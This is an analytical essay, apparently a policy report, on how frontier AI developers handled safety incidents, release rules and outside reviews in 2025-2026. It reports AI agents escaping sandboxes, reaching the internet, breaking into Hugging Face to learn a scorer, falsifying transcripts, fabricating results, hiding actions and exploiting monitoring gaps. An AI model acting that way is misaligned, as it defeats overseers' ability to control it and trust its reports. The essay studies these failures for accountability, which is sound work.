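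OpenAI's safety case for this training had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. But the safety case didn't include the next step, that someone would promptly stop the run.

The August work had also not prevented the gap, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes to a configuration error. Either OpenAI's August testing missed the error, or somebody introduced it afterwards, in which case OpenAI would need to repeat such tests whenever the environment changes.

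### The second pause

OpenAI stopped the affected run and decided not to resume training that model, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. It then paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. It decided to resume this work only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further attacks on its own system.

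This pause was broader than the one in August, when smaller runs and tests continued. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one incident, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI's own report gives the September incident as the reason for the pause.

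OpenAI told Condon that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was prioritising by severity "as best as we can" and adding resources, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. This suggests that OpenAI had more incidents than its staff could easily handle, and a rule that relies on quick human judgements would work poorly in those conditions.

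### How training resumed

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October and announced the restart on 23 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the incident on 20 September, although OpenAI decided on the wider pause somewhat later.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training to offline environments and had its strongest models try to break out of them. The models found previously unknown software flaws and set-up mistakes that let them escape from sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate across tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI fixed these problems before restarting training.

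In September, OpenAI looked for unknown routes out before restarting, whereas in July it had mainly closed the route it knew about. The agents found several other routes, so restarting after a simple repair would probably have been risky.

In its summary of the exercise, OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out difficult routes that the monitors would miss, or easy routes that they would detect. A detectable route is safe only if staff act on the alert, and in September they took two and a half hours to do so.

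A rule triggered by an alert also fails if no alert is raised. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

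OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before the October restart, and its central stop control should remove the mechanical part of the delay. But in September, staff were also unsure whether they should stop the run, and a faster shutdown doesn't resolve that uncertainty. OpenAI could test how well staff now handle this decision by running unannounced drills that plant a severe alert in an ordinary run and record how long it takes someone to order a stop.

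## When do approval steps and release rules fail to bind?

Developers have skipped their own approval steps, launched models before publishing the safety documents, read their rules in ways that let a launch go ahead, and rewritten rules that were about to become burdensome. A release should be easier to control than a run in progress, because the developer chooses the release date and writes the rules beforehand, while staff who respond to an alert may have only minutes to decide whether to stop a run.

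### Skipped approvals

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a process for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review, and Microsoft says GPT-4 was one of the models reviewed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. He said that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased, and that he had heard Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

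Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, disputed this at the time. According to the NZ Herald, he said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. Semafor criticised Microsoft in 2023 for not revealing at first that it had tested its chatbot in India, or what it might have learned there.

Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, but later reporting supports him. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. One of OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by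 the Journal's reporter Keach Hagey, adds that Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Both summaries rely on the Journal's reporting, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

A similar dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. Altman reportedly wrote that OpenAI's legal team thought the model didn't need the joint board's review, but the company's lead counsel denied saying so. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra reports that he was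 assuming the lawyer's version of events, so his testimony doesn't help establish what happened.

Schizer is still right about the principle. If an unreviewed model turns out to be harmless, the company has been lucky, and the directors still don't know how many other models were released without review. The joint board could review only the models that somebody submitted, and OpenAI's directors relied on the chief executive to tell them about any that weren't submitted. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a technical control would have stopped an unapproved model from reaching users.

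A change much smaller than a new model can also bypass review. Early on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI altered the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, and Grok began bringing up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. The company's review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how the process had failed.

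xAI had received a warning three months earlier, in February, when an employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation (Fortune, 2025). Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI withdrew the instruction after users, who could read the prompt, spotted it.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes three measures that xAI promised after the May incident: publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, adding checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and staffing a team around the clock to catch bad answers that automated systems miss. The review checks matter most, but their value depends on how xAI implemented them. If review is only a rule for staff, an employee in a hurry can skip it. A server that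 rejects any new prompt without a second authorised person's signature would prevent that.

Publishing the prompts helps outsiders notice a change after it has taken effect, but gives them no say in it. In July 2025, xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and this time there was no talk of a rogue employee. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the complaints that followed.

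### Rushed tests and late documents

More often, developers carry out the required step but leave too little time for it. In 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. The following spring, some of its safety staff felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol to meet a May launch date that company leaders had already set for GPT-4o, according to three people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The Sun Journal also reported that OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the product before testing began.

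In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess some models, compared with months for earlier ones. A shorter period may be enough for automated tests, which run quickly and can be sped up with more computers. But the expert probing and laboratory studies that OpenAI relies on when automated results are unclear take time.

A fixed launch date can also make a test less useful. If the tests finish a day before the launch, nobody can investigate a worrying result without delaying the release. Leaders then have to decide whether to postpone an announced date over an unconfirmed concern.

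System cards were late or missing in the same period. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google called the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental but made it available to the public in late March 2025. It published the model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later.

A developer that publishes a card late may have finished all its tests on time and been slow to write them up. But outsiders can't tell whether it did, and for the first few weeks of use they can't find out whether anybody tested for a danger that worries them. Having to publish on the day of launch also makes it harder for staff to overlook a gap in the testing, because somebody has to describe it in print.

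By 2026, OpenAI was publishing system cards for its main releases, including GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. People now argue more often about which changes are large enough to need new tests and a new card. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to "Deep Think", a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

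Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a Google spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson said Google had also run extra safety evaluations, which found nothing to prevent a release. Seven days after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

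Gallagher's inference that the new Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along, and that users therefore had an unannounced frontier model for seven days, is plausible but unproven. She writes for the Midas Project, which tracks how developers change or break their safety policies and which put the questions to Google. Even if Google's account is true, its first answer was poor. A 2.7-fold rise in a score is a material increase in performance whatever the underlying model, and a framework based only on that model's name would miss it. If Google did run the extra evaluations, it could have settled most of the dispute by publishing them.

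### xAI's limit on lying

A vague rule lets a developer argue about what it requires, but a precise rule can also fail. xAI's rule on lying failed within a week, even though it was about as precise as such a rule can be.

In August 2025, xAI published a full version of its safety framework, six months after its own deadline. The framework barred the deployment of any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will say things it believes to be false under pressure. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a reported lying rate of 71.9 per cent.

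xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply, because the model was for coding. There is something to this. Most of the danger from a lying chatbot comes from people believing what it tells them, and a tool that mainly edits programs makes fewer claims about the world. But a coding agent reports on its own work, and a developer who can't trust the report may approve code that doesn't do what the agent says. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control of a model is greater for agents, since they act as well as talk.

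The timing counts against xAI more than either argument does. The company finished the framework a week before the launch, when it must have known a coding model was coming, so it could have written the exemption into the rule. An exemption that appears only after a model has failed looks like a way around the result, even if the reasoning behind it is sound.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. If the score came from 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move it by about 1.6 points, so a result of 49 can't reliably separate a model that lies slightly less than half the time from one that lies slightly more. (The same calculation leaves no doubt about 71.9.) A developer that took the limit seriously could require the score to clear it by a few points, to allow for the noise. It could also choose a stricter limit, as few people would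 want to rely on a model that lies in 49 tests out of 100.

xAI can also train a model on the kind of question that MASK contains, and a low score would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves under other kinds of pressure. Any limit that depends on one public benchmark has this weakness, which is a reason to use the "holistic judgment" that OpenAI prefers. However, xAI's framework made the breach easy to see, and OpenAI's method lacks that advantage.

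### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI launched it without safeguards that the company's own framework required for that level.

The safeguards in question are meant to prevent misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI says in the introduction to the model's safety report that it is "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argues that the framework's wording is ambiguous, and that it meant to require these safeguards only when a model can also work by itself over long periods. Gallagher notes that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler found no ambiguity in the text.

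OpenAI's reading of the rule's purpose has some merit. A model that stops every few minutes to ask for instructions has less opportunity to carry out an attack of its own than one that works unattended for a day. OpenAI also disclosed the discrepancy voluntarily.

OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for this kind of autonomy. On its reading, the safeguards are compulsory only when a model has that autonomy, so whether they apply depends on what the company assumes. OpenAI treated the model as High for hacking as a precaution, but assumed that the autonomy condition wasn't met. It could have applied the same caution to autonomy, and the disputed wording would then have made no difference to the launch.

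Nobody has shown that GPT-5.3-Codex did any harm as a result. But five months later, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face after working for days with little supervision, so the danger that the safeguards address was real. The break-in doesn't settle what the framework required in February, but it suggests that a company unsure of its own rule would do better to follow the stricter reading until it amends the text.

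No independent body could decide before the launch whether the developer had followed its own framework. A court or regulator might rule on this afterwards, because California's law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but by then customers would have been using the model for months.

### Why Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

Anthropic was more open and changed the rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to put certain safeguards in place, or pause, if a model reached certain capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development when adequate safeguards weren't ready. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

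Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, says one reason for the change was the pressure the old rules created. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a commercially devastating slowdown while rivals carried on. This produced "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

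His explanation deserves some weight because it is awkward for an insider to admit. It also fits what was happening to the tests. A clear failure leaves little to argue about, but once the tests were saturated, the decision depended on judgement, which is much easier to sway than a score. On this view, a rule with a very severe consequence leads developers to measure their models less honestly, and a developer may learn more about its models if less depends on the results.

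Anthropic's other reason is competition. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". If, for example, the nearest rival is three months behind, a pause by the leader delays a dangerous model by three months at most. The rival then builds it, possibly with weaker safeguards, and the company that paused has less influence over what happens next. If the rival is two years behind, a pause allows time for research and regulation, so a condition about the size of the lead makes some sense.

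In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that training a frontier model takes billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing firms that supply the money won't accept commitments that reduce their returns. In their view, a company that starts out caring about safety therefore has to behave like any other if it wants to stay at the frontier. The change to Anthropic's policy is what they predicted, and Karnofsky and Kaplan both describe the same pressure.

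Gallagher writes that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, and Kaplan says nearly the same, but they disagree about what Anthropic should have done. It could have kept its pledge to pause as a standard for others to match. Such a pledge also gives a company a strong reason to build its safeguards early, because finishing late would be so expensive. Without it, a team that needs another month to finish a safeguard has less bargaining power. And because only Anthropic can say whether its lead is significant, it is hard for anyone else to hold the company to the new condition.

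In place of the pledge, Anthropic relies more on publishing what it knows, in Risk Reports and in roadmaps of planned safety work. Its August 2026 report disclosed that classifiers were missing from its feedback platforms, which nobody outside the company had discovered. The report also raised two of the company's risk ratings, but the new policy doesn't make clear how high a rating must be before Anthropic has to stop doing something.

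Anthropic also keeps its legal duties separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Shortly before California's law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk levels but no safeguards tied to them. If she is right, complying with the framework requires little of Anthropic, which could also weaken the policy without breaking the law.

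The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but the seven outside experts who graded nine companies for the index still gave Anthropic's safety framework the highest grade, a B−.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since supported keeping a slowdown or pause available as an option, and the head of Google DeepMind has also backed the idea of a pause. According to the index, this would first require several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the three has said what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

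OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 show that a developer can stop by itself, at least for a couple of weeks. But the company chose those pauses after specific incidents, and the old pledge was meant for a longer stop with no obvious end.

### Releases that developers restricted or withheld

Developers sometimes restrict a release because of an inconvenient finding. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview instead of offering it to the public. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in software, including in virtually every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks without human help, in some cases for less than $50 a run. A wide release would have given criminals the same ability before anyone had repaired the flaws.

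Anthropic kept to that decision but did not fully control access to the model. In April, a few contractors with an improperly obtained key could use it for about two weeks. A developer that withholds a model from the public also needs to know exactly who else has access.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so it gave the model's full hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in September 2026, while the public version refused advanced hacking requests. This let OpenAI sell the model for everything else. But the public version still has those abilities, so the restriction works only as well as the refusals and classifiers that enforce it. A gap like the one on Anthropic's feedback platforms would remove much of the protection without any announced change of policy.

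The clearest case of a developer giving up a launch is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it because it didn't reliably stay within its limits. No capability threshold required that decision, and a company that wanted to go ahead could have used that as an excuse.

All three decisions cost the companies less money than a long pause would have. Anthropic could still supply Mythos Preview to selected customers, OpenAI could sell most of GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, and GPT-6.2 followed in November, the month after GPT-6.1 had been due. The decisions may have been sincere, but they are weak evidence about what either company would do if safety required it to sell nothing new for a year, which is the situation Anthropic's old pledge covered.

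In one case, a government department, not the developer, halted a release. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards, in June 2026, having judged those safeguards good enough for a public release. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model under an export-control directive, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute says that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

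An order like this is hard to ignore, but it has drawbacks as a way to control releases. It came after the launch, when customers were already using the model. Export controls also exist to keep technology from foreign rivals, so they may miss a model that is dangerous mainly at home. The government has been trying to get involved earlier. An executive order of 2 June 2026 seeks official access to AI models before their release, according to Mint's *Microsoft says regulatory oversight of AI essential*. Access would let officials test a model before launch, but they would still need the authority to act on the results.

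### Who could have said no?

| Case | Who could refuse | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | The joint safety board, if it knew | Conflicting accounts from insiders and Microsoft |
| Grok's prompt | A second employee | The prompt, if xAI publishes the version in use |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Unclear | The benchmark score, but not the extra evaluations |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | xAI's management | Both the limit and the score |
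| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from its safety group | The framework's wording and the safety report |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | That the public can't buy it, but not who has access |
| GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities | OpenAI's leadership | Whether the public version refuses |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's leadership | That it didn't come out, but not how badly it did in tests |
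| Fable 5 | Anthropic, then the US government | That the government suspended it |

Outsiders could check xAI's limit on lying more easily than any of the other rules, yet xAI broke it immediately. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though outsiders could check very little about it. Transparency is useful because it lets critics point to a breach on the day it happens, but someone must still be able and willing to refuse a launch. In most of these cases, the people who could refuse worked for the company that wanted to launch.

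The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, and calls the company's thresholds "effectively non-binding". It couldn't establish which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release unless senior executives agreed. It also asks Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable thresholds. These would help outsiders, but Grok Code Fast 1 shows that a measurable threshold has little effect when nobody is responsible for acting on it.

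The institute recommends that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which now only gives advice. There are two reasons to doubt that this would have changed the outcomes described here. No published account says that the group objected to GPT-5.3-Codex or any of the other disputed launches, so leaders may have had nothing to override. The group's members are also employees, and a committee that could block a product worth billions would soon come under pressure over who sits on it. A more modest rule would let leaders overrule the group but require them to disclose each override and publish the group's reasons. That would be embarrassing enough to discourage casual overrides, and outsiders would learn how often they happen.

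Gallagher thinks better checking won't be enough while developers also write the standards, because if a company sets itself an easy rule, an auditor can only confirm that the company followed it. She compares this with accounting, where an independent board writes the rules for company accounts and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would decide what results it wants and licensed private bodies would compete to develop the technical methods.

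Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued for leaving the standards open because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to identify the best ones. There is some support for this. xAI's benchmark limit was crude from the start, and a law that fixed it in place would have preserved its faults. Accounting rules also cover practices that change slowly, whereas some of the tests that developers relied on in 2025 were useless a year later. But this is mainly an argument against putting technical details in a statute. An expert body could revise them every few months and, unlike a developer, would have no model of its own to launch.

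Until such a body exists, developers could make their own rules harder to escape by applying any change only to models they begin training afterwards. xAI would then have had to withhold Grok Code Fast 1 or admit that it was breaking its rule, and OpenAI could have clarified its wording for the next model but not for the one it was about to release. A company would sometimes have to follow a mistaken rule for one more model. If the drawbacks were too great, it could make an exception, provided that it published the exception and its reasons before the launch.

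## How independent are the reviews that follow a failure?

After a breakdown, the developer usually decides who investigates. It can write its own postmortem, report to a committee of its board, or invite an outside organisation to look at its records. Inviting an outsider doesn't make a review independent, because the company may still settle what the outsider sees and publishes. Four questions help to judge how independent a review is:

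- **Scope.** Who chooses the events, dates and questions that it covers?
- **Access.** Who controls the records, the models and the staff?
- **Editing.** Who may change the report or remove parts of it?
- **Action.** Who must do something about the findings?

### Reviews inside the company

In a company postmortem, the developer controls all four. The advantage is that staff know the systems and can search everything. No outsider has yet searched nearly as many transcripts as the 481 million that Anthropic scanned for break-ins.

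The disadvantage is that the company also decides what to leave out. OpenAI's first post about the Hugging Face attack omitted the earlier warnings, and Anthropic's first account of its own incidents put too little blame on the models. Anthropic corrected its account, but it found its fourth incident only because staff were assembling transcripts for METR. Expecting an outside review can therefore improve a company's own work before the review starts.

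A board committee is further removed from the people who made the mistake. OpenAI said in September 2024 that its leaders would brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations. It also said that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release. No outside reviewer of OpenAI has that power.

The committee's access to information is weaker. Directors who rely on briefings learn what executives choose to tell them, as the dispute over the GPT-4 test in India suggests. The committee's members are also directors of the company they are checking, and outsiders can judge their work only by what OpenAI publishes. A committee could fix part of this by hiring its own investigators, who would report directly to it.

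### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits.

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the hacking test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question, and the review found that the test did contribute, mainly because some of its tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way.

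That finding is useful, but it concerns a test that other people built. The agreement excluded the questions most likely to implicate OpenAI, and limiting the scope in this way can prevent a finding without anyone having to suppress it. The investigators could not assess how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the safeguards had worked, or how well OpenAI had investigated and planned its corrections.

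The investigators' access improved as the work went on. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That selection was bound to contain many intruders, so it was poor evidence of how many agents stayed out of the attack. After METR pointed out the gaps in two private drafts, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, of which the investigators would have had only about a fifth if the review had ended after the second visit.

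The investigators also checked the selection by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95 per cent of the messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

The investigators could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't do reruns like those that led Anthropic to change its view of its own incidents. They could read what the model had written about its reasons, but they couldn't test whether those reasons explained its behaviour.

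### An AI reading the records of other AIs

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. At 250 words a minute, one person would need roughly 50 hours to read a million tokens, so three people could not have read 1,300 transcripts in six days, or even in six months. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

GPT-5.6 Sol was itself under investigation, as it accounted for about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. METR reports that it made mistakes, such as omitting a large amount of data from a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had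 a second copy of Sol check the summary, it suggested that the first copy might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the plan.

The third problem is that Sol could have lied. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught one. A competitor's model could have repeated part of the analysis as a check, but OpenAI would have had to let it read confidential records.

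The records were also suspect. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scoring program would read their transcripts, and some worked on ways to falsify them. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained a false record of something an agent had done. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed some cases the investigators already knew about.

The falsifications found were all small, obvious trials, so they probably didn't distort the main findings. METR saw no agent succeed in altering a transcript afterwards, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI had also copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that held it. Logs are the most reliable evidence in an ordinary investigation of a computer failure, but investigators of AI agents now need a copy that the agents could never have reached.

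### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could remove any information from the report that wasn't already public. METR could state whether the removals mattered, and it wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. One noted removal concerned how the main model was trained and used, which is relevant to the cause of the failure. OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

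OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators revised it in response. They write that they stand by their conclusions, but admit they worried that a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. That worry affected their judgement calls about drafting and redactions.

That admission is stronger evidence about the review's independence than any single redaction. METR took no payment, but an investigator who needs an invitation to the next incident has a reason to be gentle, even if the company asks for nothing. Cotra wrote more freely in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), where she called the attack a "major warning shot" and stressed that she wasn't speaking for her employer or the other investigators.

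The review still changed the public account. In July, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. The investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of setting up their message board. They went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they thought the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI wasn't running any such check. So protecting the answers better would not have removed the agents' main motive.

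OpenAI's August report doesn't independently confirm this, because it draws partly on the outside investigation. The investigators didn't vouch for OpenAI's report either. METR did not see it before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope.

As critics of these terms argue, a review shouldn't be called independent when the company sets the dates, picks the data and can cut the text. But OpenAI let outside reviewers in while its own investigation was still going on, extended their work twice when they found the data inadequate, and showed them unredacted reasoning. Without the review, the public would have had only the company's word for what the agents did and why.

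### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic offered better terms for the investigation of its own four incidents, which it announced on 9 September. METR got an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but an extension still requires both sides to agree.

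The eight weeks following the announcement ended on 4 November. As of 23 November, METR's *Updates* listed no report on the incidents, so the public had only Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic and METR may have extended the work, and a thorough report could easily take longer than planned.

METR published a report about Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was a separate project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The researchers studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

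METR could state these conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms allowed METR to disclose the redactions and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

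His argument is reasonable, and it applies to many reviews of frontier developers, because evidence about a danger can often also be used to make progress. Readers then have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has no model to sell. A second evaluator with the same access could improve this further by checking the unredacted version and publishing only whether it agrees with METR.

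METR has also shown that it will disagree with a company that gives it access. In March 2026, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak (METR, 2026). It would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A review done after release can count the absence of a major incident as evidence, but that evidence doesn't help anyone deciding whether to release the next model.

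Two months later, METR (2026) went further and wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. In November, METR added that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had compared that report with a private version and other internal data, so someone who read only the public report could not have reached this judgement.

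### The Frontier Risk Report

The reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic each cover one company, while METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covers four. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' chains of thought and examine unpublished company information. The report covers only AI agents that intentionally cause harm within an AI company. It examines what harmful actions they could take, why they might try, and what opportunities they would have.

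Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's description of the terms of its review. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which of their non-public evidence could appear in the public report. They had no other editorial control.

The public report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of sandboxes, some fabricated results, and some tried to hide what they had done. A developer with ten such cases might attribute them to its own training methods, but that explanation is less plausible when its competitors have similar cases.

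The number 44 doesn't show which company has the worst problem, because it depends on how hard each company looked and how much it told METR. A careful developer could appear worse than a careless one. METR's scope also excludes criminals who misuse a model and safeguards that nobody has switched on, so a developer could do well in the report and still have a gap like the one on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

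Separately, METR has tested the internal monitoring of Anthropic and OpenAI for weaknesses and found new ones at both.

### Regular investigations of the causes

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR proposed a standard procedure for incidents in which an agent seriously misbehaves. Developers would log every such incident and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them.

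The Decoder describes a full investigation as having two parts. In the first, investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, whether the models deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. In the second, they would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned correction addresses the cause.

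To investigate a failure fully, independent reviewers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

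The Hugging Face review was close to that narrow first stage. It covered much of what happened but almost nothing about the cause, and no outside investigation of the cause has followed. Starting narrow carries this risk because public interest fades once the first report is out, and the company then has little reason to pay for a longer and possibly more embarrassing one. A developer could avoid this by agreeing to both stages at the start.

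### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators already have access when something goes wrong, so nobody has to negotiate it during a crisis.

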